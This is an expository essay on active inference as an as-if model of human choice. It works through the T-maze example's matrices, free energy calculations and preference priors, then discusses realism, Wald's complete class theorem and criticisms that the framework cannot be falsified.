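# Active inference as an as-if model of behaviour: identifying its priors and likelihoods and testing its predictions

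## The parts of an active inference model of a choice task

Active inference models perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. An agent holds a probabilistic model of how its observations arise, revises its beliefs as observations come in, and takes the actions that this model makes most probable. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the framework, and the textbook *Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022) presents it as a general account of brain and behaviour based on a single imperative, to minimise a quantity called free energy.

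Psychologists and psychiatrists also use active inference more narrowly. They give a person a task with a few options and uncertain rewards, record the choices, and look for the beliefs and preferences that would lead an active inference agent to choose the same way. Used like this, active inference is an as-if model, meaning that it is meant to describe which actions occur, not the calculations that take place in the person. How much this teaches us about the person depends on whether the choices reveal those beliefs and preferences, how well the model predicts new choices, and how it compares with expected utility theory (people pick the option with the best average payoff) and reinforcement learning (people learn by trial and error which options pay). Answering these questions requires knowing the parts of the model, which one small task is enough to show.

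### The T-maze and its matrices

Schwartenbeck and Friston (2016), in *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry*, use a T-shaped maze, a common task in this literature, as their worked example. The subject starts in the middle. A reward lies in either the left or the right arm, and a cue at the bottom of the maze shows which. The subject has two moves and must stay in an arm after entering it. If the subject doesn't already know where the reward is, it makes sense to read the cue first and then go where it points.

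Since the subject cannot see where the reward is, the modeller writes the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the true state is hidden, observations give evidence about it, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Each of the eight hidden states here combines a location (middle, left arm, right arm or cue) with a context (reward left or reward right). There are seven possible observations. The likelihood mapping A is a 7 by 8 matrix that holds the subject's assumed probability of each observation given each hidden state. In the table below, L and R stand for reward left and reward right.

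| Observation | Middle, L | Middle, R | Left arm, L | Left arm, R | Right arm, L | Right arm, R | Cue, L | Cue, R | Preference (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left arm, reward | 0 | 0 | p | q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Left arm, nothing | 0 | 0 | q | p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Right arm, reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | q | p | 0 | 0 | +4 |
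| Right arm, nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p | q | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Cue points left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue points right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mapping is certain in the middle and at the cue but uncertain in the arms, where a subject who picks the correct arm finds the reward with a high probability p and misses it with probability q = 1 − p.

The transition probabilities B specify how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action. B has one matrix for each of the four actions. "Go left" takes the subject to the left arm from anywhere except the right arm. No action changes the context. The prior over initial states, D, puts the subject in the middle and makes the two contexts equally likely.

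The last column of the table lists the prior preferences, C, on a logarithmic scale, so exponentiating them gives relative probabilities. A reward is therefore exp(4), or about 55, times as likely as a neutral observation and nearly 3,000 times as likely as an empty arm. These probabilities stand in for utilities and are not forecasts, for reasons explained below.

Another component, the habit prior E, gives each policy a baseline probability that does not depend on the policy's expected results. A policy here is a sequence of actions, whereas in reinforcement learning it is a rule that assigns actions to states. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) includes such a prior. Schwartenbeck and Friston left habits out of their simulation of 128 trials, which amounts to making E flat.

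These matrices describe the agent's beliefs about the maze. Friston and colleagues call such beliefs the generative model and distinguish them from the generative process, the rules by which the world actually produces observations. The two agree in the worked example, but a participant who distrusted the experimenter's cue would need a different A for the same maze, with less than certainty in the last two columns. Schwartenbeck and Friston think that writing down the matrices is the easy part and that the hard part is deciding what the hidden states of a task are.

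### Variational free energy: revising beliefs

After an observation, Bayes' rule fixes what the subject should believe about the hidden state. In large models the exact calculation is out of reach, so active inference replaces it with a minimisation. Take any candidate belief Q(s), a probability distribution over hidden states, and score it by its variational free energy:

F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)]

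KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and E[…] is an average, here taken over Q. In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) call the KL term "complexity", because it measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and they call the average log probability "accuracy", because it measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. F is never less than −ln P(o), the "surprise" of the observation, and equals it when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior.

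Suppose the subject has entered the left arm and found the reward, with p = 0.98. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) uses this value for the same maze. If the subject still believed that the contexts were equally likely, complexity would be zero and F would be 1.97. Moving to odds of 98 to 2 raises complexity to 0.60 but lowers F to 0.69. No other belief gives a lower F, because 0.69 is ln 2, the surprise of an event that had even odds.

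### Expected free energy: scoring actions

Variational free energy is about observations already made. Choosing an action requires a score for observations that have not happened yet, and this is the expected free energy G. For a policy π,

G(π) = −E[ln P(o; C)] − E[KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)]]

where both averages run over the observations that the subject's own model predicts under that policy, and P(o; C) is the preference probability of an observation. The first term is minus the expected log preference. The second is minus the information gain: the expected change in the subject's beliefs from the observation that the action will produce. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, in *Active inference and epistemic value*, call the two components extrinsic and epistemic value. Lower G is better, so a policy scores well if it brings preferred outcomes, or teaches the subject something, or both.

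The same number splits another way:

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o; C)] + E[H[P(o | s)]]

The KL term is the risk, the distance between predicted and preferred observations. The other term is the ambiguity, the average uncertainty (entropy, H) that would remain about the observation if the subject knew the hidden state. In the T-maze, only the arms are ambiguous, because they are the only places where the same state can produce two different observations.

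With Schwartenbeck and Friston's preferences and p = 0.98, the options for the first move have the following scores, looking one step ahead. The scores are rounded and given in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

| First move | Expected log preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | −4.72 | 0 | 4.72 | 0 | 4.72 |
| Enter either arm | −4.72 | 0.60 | 4.03 | 0.10 | 4.13 |
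| Go to the cue | −4.72 | 0.69 | 4.03 | 0 | 4.03 |

The expected log preference is the same for every move, because an arm entered without knowing the context yields +4 or −4 with equal probability, which averages to the neutral value. The moves differ only in how much information they give about the context. Visiting the cue reveals the context completely, entering an arm reveals it almost completely, and staying put reveals nothing.

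### The choice rule, and why the cue comes first

To turn scores into choices, the model applies a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into probabilities while keeping their order:

P(π) = exp(ln E(π) − γG(π)) / Σ exp(ln E(π′) − γG(π′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all policies. The action precision γ sets how consistently the policy with the lowest expected free energy wins. At γ = 0 only habit counts, and as γ grows the choice approaches a strict "take the best". (Da Costa and colleagues print the habit term once with a minus sign, which taken literally would make habitual actions rarer. The plus sign is the consistent one.)

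With flat habits and γ = 1, the table above gives the cue a probability of 0.30 as the first move, slightly more than the 0.27 for each arm, and the middle 0.15. Van Oostrum and colleagues use milder preferences, with log values of 3 for a reward, 2 for a neutral observation and 1 for a loss. They get the same first-move probabilities because the reward and loss values again average to the neutral value.

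The cue's one-step score is only 0.10 nats better than an arm's, and this margin equals the ambiguity that comes from the arm's 2 per cent unreliability. If p were 1, entering an arm would be as informative as reading the cue, and the scores would be equal. What a subject learns in the arm is useless because they can no longer leave, but information gain counts every change of belief, whether or not the subject can act on it.

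Looking two steps ahead does not automatically fix this. The table of policies in van Oostrum and colleagues gives "left arm, then cue" the same probability as "cue, then left arm", although their transition rules don't let the agent move from an arm to the cue. If the agent really cannot leave an arm, summing the two steps as they do leaves the options almost equal, at 0.287 for the cue first and 0.285 for each arm. This is because the sum counts a second observation in the same arm as new information.

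The larger advantage of the cue appears only if the second move can depend on what the cue shows. The fixed sequence "cue, then left" has an expected log preference of zero in the arm, since the cue will point right half the time. A subject who plans to follow the cue expects 0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 4 = 3.84. The basic scheme scores fixed sequences and rescores them after each observation. A recursive variant called sophisticated inference makes plans in which later moves depend on earlier observations. Champion, Bowman and colleagues describe it in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* as a form of backward induction. Two modellers can therefore both fit "active inference" to the T-maze while assuming quite different degrees of foresight.

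Suppose the cue has pointed right. The subject now knows the context and can learn nothing more about it from the remaining moves, so the choice depends only on preferences. The right arm is worth 3.84, the left arm −3.84 and the other locations 0, so at γ = 1 the subject enters the right arm about 96 per cent of the time. In the single trial that Schwartenbeck and Friston display, the subject visits the cue first and then enters the arm it indicates.

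The order of moves therefore depends on the parameters, and small changes upset it:

- Raising γ from 1 to 10 lifts the one-step probability of the cue from 0.30 to 0.57.
- Softening the value of an empty arm from −4 to −2 makes a blind entry worth +1 on average, and the subject then goes straight into one of the arms more than three times in four.
- A habit that makes the left arm twice as likely beforehand adds ln 2, or 0.69, to its score, seven times the cue's margin.

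Choices are informative about parameters only because of this sensitivity, though some parameters, such as γ and the preference precision λ (a multiplier on C), can have partly interchangeable effects on choices.

In Schwartenbeck and Friston's model, the subject infers γ from trial to trial instead of using a fixed value, starting from a gamma distribution with α and β both equal to 2, which gives an expected γ of 1. Models also differ in how they get from policies to a single action. Van Oostrum and colleagues draw a policy at random from the softmax and carry out its next action, whereas Da Costa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all policies that share a next action and take the action with the largest total. The second rule is deterministic, but a model that has to assign a probability to every recorded human choice, including unlikely ones, needs some randomness at this stage.

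### Why preferences are probabilities

Active inference models write preferences as probabilities so that preferences and information gain can be added in the same units. A preference expressed as a log probability can then be traded off against learning without a separate exploration bonus. Risk is also a divergence between two probability distributions, so it is defined only if preferences form a distribution. Friston and colleagues set the utility of an outcome equal to the log of its prior probability, which makes extrinsic value equal to expected utility. The literature sometimes describes this by saying that agents "expect" what they want, which can be confusing.

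Any list of utilities can also be converted into a preference distribution by exponentiating and normalising, and adding a constant to every utility leaves that distribution unchanged. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant can change the model's choices, because it changes how much the utilities weigh against information gain, whose scale is fixed by the subject's beliefs. In expected utility theory, this rescaling would not change which option is best.

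Schwartenbeck and Friston treat reward as still meaningful but absorbed into the agent's expectations. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe the framework as an attempt to dispense with reward, and say that hardly anyone has studied how to specify the distribution that replaces it. They simulated agents in a grid of nine squares whose goal was the opposite corner. Some agents had "hard" preferences, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had "soft" preferences, with the probability spread out. Some also had a separate preference for each time step, marking out a route. Agents with a hard preference for every step all reached the corner from the eighth episode on, but learned less about how the grid worked. Agents without the intermediate goals made more mistakes but eventually discovered all six routes. So the form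 of C, which modellers often choose for convenience, changes what the agent does and learns.

### Preferences and the marginal likelihood

Many papers confusingly write preferences as P(o), which is also the standard symbol for the marginal likelihood, the probability of an observation under the generative model after averaging over the hidden states. Champion and colleagues object that these are different distributions and that some of the earlier literature treated them as the same. They cite a 2019 paper by Thomas Parr and Karl Friston that called the preference "the same as the evidence (a.k.a., marginal likelihood)" for a model. Friston and colleagues had likewise associated extrinsic value with expected log evidence in 2016.

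The T-maze shows why the preference distribution should be separate from the subject's predictions. A subject who enters an arm without seeing the cue predicts a reward with probability one half, but their preferences make a reward nearly 3,000 times as probable as an empty arm. If the two distributions were the same, the subject would either be almost certain of a reward or have no preference for one. Champion and colleagues prove that if the preference distribution shares both its likelihood, P(o | s), and its posterior, P(s | o), with the generative model, then preferences over states must equal the prior over initial states. In the maze, the subject would then most prefer to be in the middle, where they start. They find this double assumption only in older presentations. Recent ones keep the distributions separate, and van Oostrum and colleagues state explicitly that the preference distribution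 is distinct from the generative model.

A subtler problem remains after the repair. Some derivations require preferences over both hidden states and observations, linked by the likelihood mapping A. Champion and colleagues show that the preferences over observations must then be a mixture of the columns of A. With p = 0.98, no mixture can make a reward in the left arm more than 49 times likelier than an empty left arm. The standard C makes it about 3,000 times likelier, so in this sense the textbook preferences are not valid.

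How much this matters depends on what the model is for. Champion and colleagues stress that coherent implementations exist, and that a modeller who sticks to preferences over observations can use either split of G given above, because the two are exactly equal. But such a modeller loses the link to a version of G that measures risk over states, and with it the only derivation of G from more basic assumptions that Champion and colleagues accept. They also discuss an alternative foundation, published by Friston and co-workers in 2023, which derives the equivalence from the physics of systems with vanishingly small random fluctuations, where observations reveal states perfectly and every version of G coincides. That condition fails in the T-maze and in nearly any useful behavioural task. A modeller who wants only to describe choices doesn't need the derivation, but then can't cite it as a reason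 to expect the description to hold.

### Several priors and two likelihoods

Schwartenbeck and Friston hold that an experimenter can infer only a subject's prior beliefs. The claim is less strange than it sounds, because "prior" has a broad meaning in this literature.

| Term | What it assigns probabilities to | In the T-maze example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior over initial states (D) | Hidden states at the start of a trial | Middle, with even odds on the contexts |
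| Prior preferences (C) | Observations, according to how much the subject wants them | Reward 55 times a neutral observation |
| Habit prior (E) | Policies, before any scoring | Flat |
| Hyperprior (α, β) | Values of the precision γ | Gamma distribution with mean 1 |
| Experimenter's prior | Values of the subject's parameters, before the data | Mean 0, variance 1/16 |

Of the subject's own priors, D is the most like an ordinary prior, because the cue overrides it. C does not respond to evidence in this way, so the modelled subject would not come to prefer empty arms even after finding a hundred in a row. Some papers also call the softmax over −G a prior over policies, but van Oostrum and colleagues question this name because G already depends on what the agent has observed.

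The experimenter's prior belongs to a different model from the subject's. Schwartenbeck and Friston distinguish the subjective model, which the subject supposedly uses, from the objective model, which contains the subjective model and which the experimenter fits to the data. The observations are cues and rewards in the subjective model and the subject's choices in the objective model.

"Likelihood" therefore means different things in the two models. In the subject's model it is the mapping A, which includes, for example, the 0.98 probability of finding the reward in the correct arm. In the experimenter's model it is the choice likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices under the fitted model. The experimenter computes it by running the subject's model on the cues and rewards that the person saw and multiplying the probabilities of the moves the person made. With the one-step scores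 and γ = 1, a trial on which someone reads the cue and then follows it contributes 0.30 × 0.96, or about 0.29. Changing the subject's A also changes this figure, because it changes the beliefs behind each move.

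## What it means to say that people act as if they were inferring, and what the claim rules out

An experimenter can run the subject's model to compute a choice likelihood without believing that the person runs it too. The same moves in the T-maze could come from someone who revises beliefs by something like Bayes' rule, follows a rule of thumb, or checks the cue out of habit. Writers on active inference often use the phrase "as if", but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

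### Three readings of the phrase

The most modest reading treats the model as a device for prediction. It is familiar from economics, where Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. A firm may behave as if it maximised profit even if nobody in it solves a maximisation problem. Philosophers of science call this attitude instrumentalism. Michael Rescorla, in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), describes instrumentalists about a Bayesian model as accepting it as a summary of how inputs map to outputs, but seeing no reason to think that the mind contains the probabilities in the model.

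In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston uses "as if" in a stronger sense, to mean a mathematical equivalence. The equations for the brain's activity, at a suitable scale, can be rewritten without loss as equations for inference under a generative model. The essay responds to *The Idealized Mind* (2025), in which the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff argues that the inferring brain is an idealisation, like the spherical cow in the physics joke. Friston's comparison is with an astronomer who treats the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity. This describes the moon's orbit exactly, and only someone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. Friston adds that the equivalence "lends itself to multiple interpretations".

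*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) derives the equivalence for a system that follows a regular flow with random fluctuations and has a boundary that makes its inside and outside independent once the state of the boundary is known. Each history of the boundary then has a most likely history of the inside and a probability distribution over histories of the outside. The paper interprets the map from that most likely history to that distribution as inference. Whether a brain meets these conditions at the scale an experimenter cares about is an empirical question. Even if it does, the result guarantees only that some generative model fits the description, not that the T-maze matrices, or any others an experimenter might write down, are the right ones.

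The process reading is probably how most outsiders understand the claim. On this reading, a state in the brain represents the odds on the two contexts, seeing the cue changes that state, and the change causes the person to enter the right arm. Rescorla calls the corresponding position realism, the view that the credences (degrees of belief) in a successful Bayesian model are mental states that cause behaviour roughly as the model describes.

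### A lookup table that chooses like a planner

A lookup table shows the difference between the readings. Suppose someone has memorised a table with three rows, one for each cue state. Before seeing a cue, they go to the cue with probability 0.30, go to each arm with probability 0.27, and otherwise stay put. After a cue pointing right, they enter the right arm with probability 0.96, and after a cue pointing left, they enter the left arm with the same probability. The planner with γ = 1 that looks one step ahead has these same choice probabilities. The table and the planner therefore give the same choice likelihood to every record of this maze, and more trials of the same kind could not be used to distinguish them.

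The planner model predicts behaviour just as well for the person with the table, but it is false as an account of process, since this person has no opinion about the contexts and never weighs information against reward. Under the equivalence reading, however, using the table can still count as inference. The person's head is in one state after a left cue and in another after a right cue, and an observer can pair these states with the beliefs "reward left" and "reward right". The equivalence requires this kind of map from internal states to beliefs about the outside world, and it holds if the person also meets the conditions on the dynamics. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd wants "as if" to mean more than an equivalence.

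A modeller who cares only about prediction still has reason to prefer the planner to the table. Suppose the experimenter announces that the reward will now turn up in the correct arm on 70 per cent of trials instead of 98 per cent. Entering an arm becomes much less informative, and the planner's probability of going to the cue first rises from 0.30 to 0.39 with no parameter changed. The table has no row for the new reward probability, so someone who kept using it would still predict 0.30, and an experimenter could detect the difference in a couple of hundred trials. A table can match any planner in any single task, but somebody has to write a new one whenever the task changes.

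If the planner also learns how often the reward is on the left, a table that matches it needs a row for every history of cues, and after 20 trials there are more than a million histories. If the order of the cues doesn't matter, the table can instead have one row for each possible count of left cues, which makes 21 rows after 20 trials. But that count is also all a Bayesian needs to work out the odds for the next trial. A person who keeps the count and uses it to choose has something very like a belief, so it is unclear what the process reading would add.

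### Rescorla's realism and where it applies

Rescorla argues that the explanatory success of a Bayesian model is a reason to believe in its credences, just as the success of physics is a reason to believe in subatomic particles. The argument does not cover every system that a Bayesian description fits. In an example Rescorla adapts from Daniel Dennett, one could "explain" why a lectern stays where it is by saying that it is sure of already being in the best place in the universe, but this adds nothing to the law of inertia.

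Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided the roots of pea plants between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, steady in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. Expected utility theory, with a suitably curved utility function, recommends the same pattern. Pea plants have no nervous system, so the philosopher Ned Block concludes that evolution can produce behaviour that conforms to the norms without any representation of probabilities, and that our perceptual systems might work the same way.

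Rescorla accepts that the plants have no credences but denies that the case generalises. The roots respond to objective features of the pots, and a simple machine could do that. Nobody has written down a prior and a likelihood for a pea plant, let alone shown that they explain several unrelated facts about root growth. Some models of perception do specify a prior and a likelihood that explain several such facts. One model of dead reckoning (keeping track of one's position from one's own movement) explains both why people overshoot more when visual motion is harder to see and why they undershoot distant targets.

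The best argument for realism is that it easily explains how people's estimates change with experience. In a dead reckoning study by Petzschner and Glasauer, estimates drifted towards the average of the distances used, as they would if people had a prior that tracked the distribution of distances. Block objects that whatever simulates a prior might also simulate a change of prior. Rescorla grants this possibility but asks for a worked-out alternative. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate, but apart from a few practice trials the participants got no feedback, so there was no reward to learn from.

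This reply is much weaker for the tasks that active inference modellers usually study. In the T-maze, the subject sees on every trial whether the reward is there, so reinforcement learning can adjust choices without any prior. Choice tasks also have fully developed rival models, whereas Rescorla's argument about perception relies on there being none. Rescorla's own account allows that perception may be close to Bayesian while deliberate decisions are not. So a reader can be a realist about the Bayesian model of motion perception and an instrumentalist about expected free energy in a maze. Neuroscience hasn't settled the matter. The main proposals are that the firing rates of a group of neurons encode the parameters of a probability distribution, or that fluctuating activity amounts to drawing samples from one, and Rescorla reports that no theory is well confirmed.

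### Dropping optimality

A modeller can use Bayesian mathematics without claiming that people are rational. *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited* (Tauber, Navarro and colleagues, 2017) separates two uses of a Bayesian model. The modeller may use it as a standard, taking priors from the actual statistics of the environment and asking how close people come to the ideal. Or the modeller may use it only to state a psychological theory precisely, and estimate from the data which priors people seem to have. In the T-maze, the first approach would fix D at even odds and A at 0.98 because those are the true values. The second would estimate both from the choices, so a good fit would not show whether the person chose well.

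*Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument. Bayesian models of cognition rely on approximations to Bayesian inference, and the paper argues that evidence that a mind approximates the Bayesian norm does not show that it satisfies the norm. The argument also applies to active inference, which replaces exact inference with the minimisation of free energy.

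Fitting the priors to the data makes the model more descriptive but harder to refute. If a modeller may choose any prior, is there any behaviour that no prior could explain? Papers on active inference often answer this question with the complete class theorem, a result from statistics.

### What the theorem assumes

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, proved the theorem in several versions. All of them concern a decision problem with the following parts.

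- A set of possible states of the world, one of which is true.
- A set of acts, and a loss for each combination of state and act.
- The probability of each observation in each state. These probabilities belong to the problem, and the decision-maker is not free to choose them.
- Decision rules. A rule gives an act, or a probability for each act, for every observation that might occur.

The risk of a rule in a given state is its average loss when that state is true. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. These definitions don't use a prior, so a person with no beliefs about the states could still see that a dominated rule is a bad one. A rule is Bayes for a given prior if no rule has a lower average risk when the states are weighted by that prior.

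Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considers the class of all decision rules that are Bayes for some prior. Under what Wald calls "weak conditions", a person using a rule outside this class could switch to one inside it and do at least as well in every state, but this does not make the original rule Bayes.

A simpler version matters most for choice experiments. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state that in problems with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. Conversely, a rule is admissible if it is Bayes for a prior that gives every state some probability. The condition on the prior is needed. If a T-maze cue is perfectly reliable, someone who ignores it and always goes left does worse than a cue-follower when the reward is on the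 right, and no better when it is on the left. Always going left is therefore dominated, but it is still Bayes for someone certain that the reward is on the left.

With infinitely many states, an admissible rule need not be Bayes for any prior. One example is reporting a single observation as the estimate of a bell curve's mean, when the loss is the squared error. This rule is only the limit of rules that are Bayes for wider and wider priors. Duanmu and Roy point out that such limits need not even be admissible when there are several means to estimate. Wald's early theorems avoid these problems by requiring the set of states to be compact (closed and bounded, in the simplest case) and the losses to vary smoothly. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, remove these conditions by allowing priors that give some states an infinitely small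 probability. They call the ordinary relationship between admissibility and Bayes optimality "somewhat fragile".

Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems With Finite Sample Spaces*, requires the set of possible observations, rather than the set of states, to be finite, and the theorem covers most estimation problems that meet this condition. Each rule in Brown's class comes from solving a series of modified problems step by step, so one prior may not be enough to generate it. Active inference papers often cite Brown for the complete class theorem.

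How much these conditions matter in the laboratory depends on the task. The T-maze has eight hidden states, so the simplest version applies. When the subject has to learn a reward probability, there are infinitely many states, but they all lie between 0 and 1, so the compactness condition still holds. The conditions could fail in a model where the subject estimates a quantity with no upper limit, such as how strongly the reward probabilities fluctuate.

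### Two states and an imperfect signal

The theorem is easiest to follow in a problem with two states, where a prize is on the left or on the right. A signal points to the correct side 80 per cent of the time, whichever side that is. The person then picks a side and loses 1 if the pick is wrong and nothing if it is correct. There are four rules for picking a side that do not involve chance. In the table, p is the prior probability that the prize is on the left.

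| Rule | Error rate if left | Error rate if right | Average error rate | Optimal when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | p is from 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always choose left | 0 | 1 | 1 − p | p is 0.8 or more |
| Always choose right | 1 | 0 | p | p is 0.2 or less |
| Oppose the signal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | never |

Someone who always picks left can be modelled as a Bayesian only if they have a strong prior for left. If the signal is correct 80% of the time, a signal pointing right exactly cancels a prior probability of 0.8 for left and leaves even odds. With a weaker prior, the person should follow the signal. Whatever the prior, always choosing against the signal is never the best choice, because it has an average error of 0.8, while following the signal has an average error of 0.2.

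A plot shows why the theorem holds. Its axes are the error rates in the left and right states, and each of the four rules is a point. Random mixtures of the four rules fill in the quadrilateral between the points, and "oppose" is the corner furthest from the origin. A prior sets the slope of a straight line, and the Bayes rule for that prior is the last point the line touches as it slides towards the origin and out of the quadrilateral. The line can only leave along the two edges that face the origin, which join "always left" to "follow" and "follow" to "always right". The admissible rules are exactly the points on those two edges.

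The drawing also shows a problem with applying the theorem to real people. Suppose a participant follows the signal on 90 per cent of trials and opposes it on the rest, perhaps from inattention. The error rate is 0.26 in both states, and always following the signal would reduce it to 0.2. The participant's rule is therefore dominated, and the theorem gives no prior for it. Nearly everyone lapses sometimes, so nearly every set of human choices falls outside the theorem if it is read strictly. A softmax with a finite γ also falls outside it, because it gives every option some probability, including the clearly worse ones. An active inference model accounts for lapses through its action precision, which is sensible but not justified by Wald's theorem.

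### "For any behaviour there is a prior"

Papers in the active inference tradition state the theorem in quite different forms. *What is value* (2012), which recasts optimal control as inference, carefully states that any admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, which need not be unique. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* (2022) also keeps the word "admissible" but lets the whole generative model vary, including the likelihood, and uses the theorem to identify a neural network's cost function with variational free energy under some such model. *Observing the Observer (I)* (2010) omits the restriction to admissible rules and states that there is always a pair of prior and loss function that makes the observed decisions optimal.

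The clinical literature has the loosest versions of the claim. *Computational psychiatry* states that the theorem holds for any pairing of a behaviour with a reward function, and concludes that a patient's prior beliefs can fully characterise that patient. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* applies the theorem to "any behavior", including pathological behaviour, and derives from it the clinical question of which beliefs a person would need to hold for the behaviour to make sense.

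The person who opposes the signal shows the problem, because no prior over left and right makes that behaviour optimal under the given reward function. Yet the looser statement isn't exactly false, because a modeller can rescue it in several ways by using "prior" more broadly.

One way to explain why someone goes against the signal is to change how accurate they believe it is. Someone who thinks it points to the correct side only 20 per cent of the time should go against it for any prior between 0.2 and 0.8. This may well be the right account of a suspicious patient, but then the likelihood mapping A, not the prior, explains the behaviour. In Wald's setting the signal's probabilities are part of the problem, and the theorem does not guarantee that changing them will account for the behaviour.

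If a person believes that the signal is uninformative and that the two sides are equally likely, every rule has the same average error, so any behaviour is optimal. Any behaviour is also optimal for a person who does not care about the prize. Indifference of this kind is consistent with every possible set of choices, so it cannot explain why the person made one set rather than another.

*What is value* replaces the cost function with prior beliefs about transitions between states, and an agent acts to make those beliefs come true. If a person chooses the side that a signal doesn't point to, a modeller could give them the prior belief "I end up on the side the signal doesn't point to", and active inference would produce the behaviour. The paper presents it as an advantage that such priors can specify movements that no value function over states can. For a person's choices the advantage is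 doubtful, since a prior of this kind can simply restate the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Clinicians may still find it useful to ask what a patient would have to believe for the behaviour to make sense, as long as they don't assume that the answer is a prior in the narrow sense. The theorem can't guarantee that a plausible answer exists. *Computational psychiatry* concedes that one could take the theorem as a licence for Bayesian "just so" stories about choice.

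### Information gain and Wald's losses

The examples so far have involved only wins and losses, but expected free energy also rewards information gain. Duanmu and Roy define a loss as a function of the state and the act. Information gain does not fit this definition, because it depends on what the person believed before and after an observation.

Wald's sequential problems include decisions about gathering information. The decision-maker looks at observations one at a time and chooses after each whether to stop or continue, and each observation may add to the loss. Information has value in these problems because it improves later decisions. Suppose a wrong choice between left and right incurs a loss of 1, and a signal is right 80 per cent of the time. If the odds on left and right are even, the signal reduces the expected loss from 0.5 to 0.2, so its value is 0.3. If the prior on left is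 0.9, the person will choose left whatever the signal shows, so its value is zero, although its expected information gain is still 0.07 nats, compared with 0.19 at even odds.

The two standards can therefore lead to different choices. For example, the task could also include a face-down card, red or black with equal probability, that has nothing to do with the prize. For a small fee, the person may turn it over before picking a side. Paying the fee raises the loss in every state and doesn't help the person find the prize, so any rule that includes it is dominated by the same rule without it. An active inference agent whose model includes the card's colour expects an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and prefers to pay any fee smaller than that. On the T-maze scale, where a reward is worth 4, the agent would give up about a sixth of a reward to learn the colour of an irrelevant card.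 People may well be curious in this way, and a model that captures this could describe them better than Wald's theory does, but the complete class theorem does not cover such behaviour.

Researchers partly acknowledge this by citing two sources for expected free energy. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* cites Wald for the part that concerns preferred outcomes and Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the design of experiments for the part that concerns information. Da Costa and colleagues likewise state that a system which settles into a steady state will look Bayes-optimal both as a decision-maker and as a designer of experiments. That result rests on assumptions about physical dynamics and does not follow from Wald's theorem.

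The theorem can still cover information gain if we suppose that the person, besides picking a side, has to report a probability for every hidden state and receives a penalty equal to minus the log of the probability given to the true one. The best report is the person's actual posterior belief, and its expected penalty is the uncertainty that remains. Lowering the expected penalty then amounts to gaining information, and the loss depends only on the state and the act, which now includes the report. This works when the person's choices don't affect how uncertain the states are to begin with, as in the T-maze, where the subject cannot influence the context. But the experimenter sees the choice and never the report, so the theorem applies to a problem that is only partly observed, which gives the modeller even more freedom than before.

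### Is the framework unfalsifiable?

This freedom has led to the complaint that nothing could count against active inference. In the blog post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes directs the complaint at the principle, calling it "an unfalsifiable tautology" and saying that its proponents accept this. Byrnes contrasts the principle with a substantive hypothesis about the cortex and thalamus that could turn out to be wrong.

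Proponents largely accept that the free energy principle can't be tested by itself. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare it with Hamilton's principle of least action in physics, which is no help in throwing a ball. They grant that the free energy principle is probably not useful in itself either. It becomes useful when a modeller commits to a particular generative model, which is a specific theory that can fail. One reader who commented on *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* similarly argued that Hamiltonian mechanics is nearly an unfalsifiable tautology too. Another doubted that active inference can be derived from the principle at all, although papers often call it a corollary. If so, the truth of the principle doesn't support an active inference model of someone's choices.

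The reply is right that a fitted T-maze model makes predictions that can be wrong, but the comparison with physics is too favourable. A physicist who has found the right equation for one ball can use it for the next, while active inference modellers write new matrices for each task. When a model fails, the modeller can always blame the matrices and keep the framework. The framework can therefore be tested only on what the modeller agrees to keep fixed from one condition to another.

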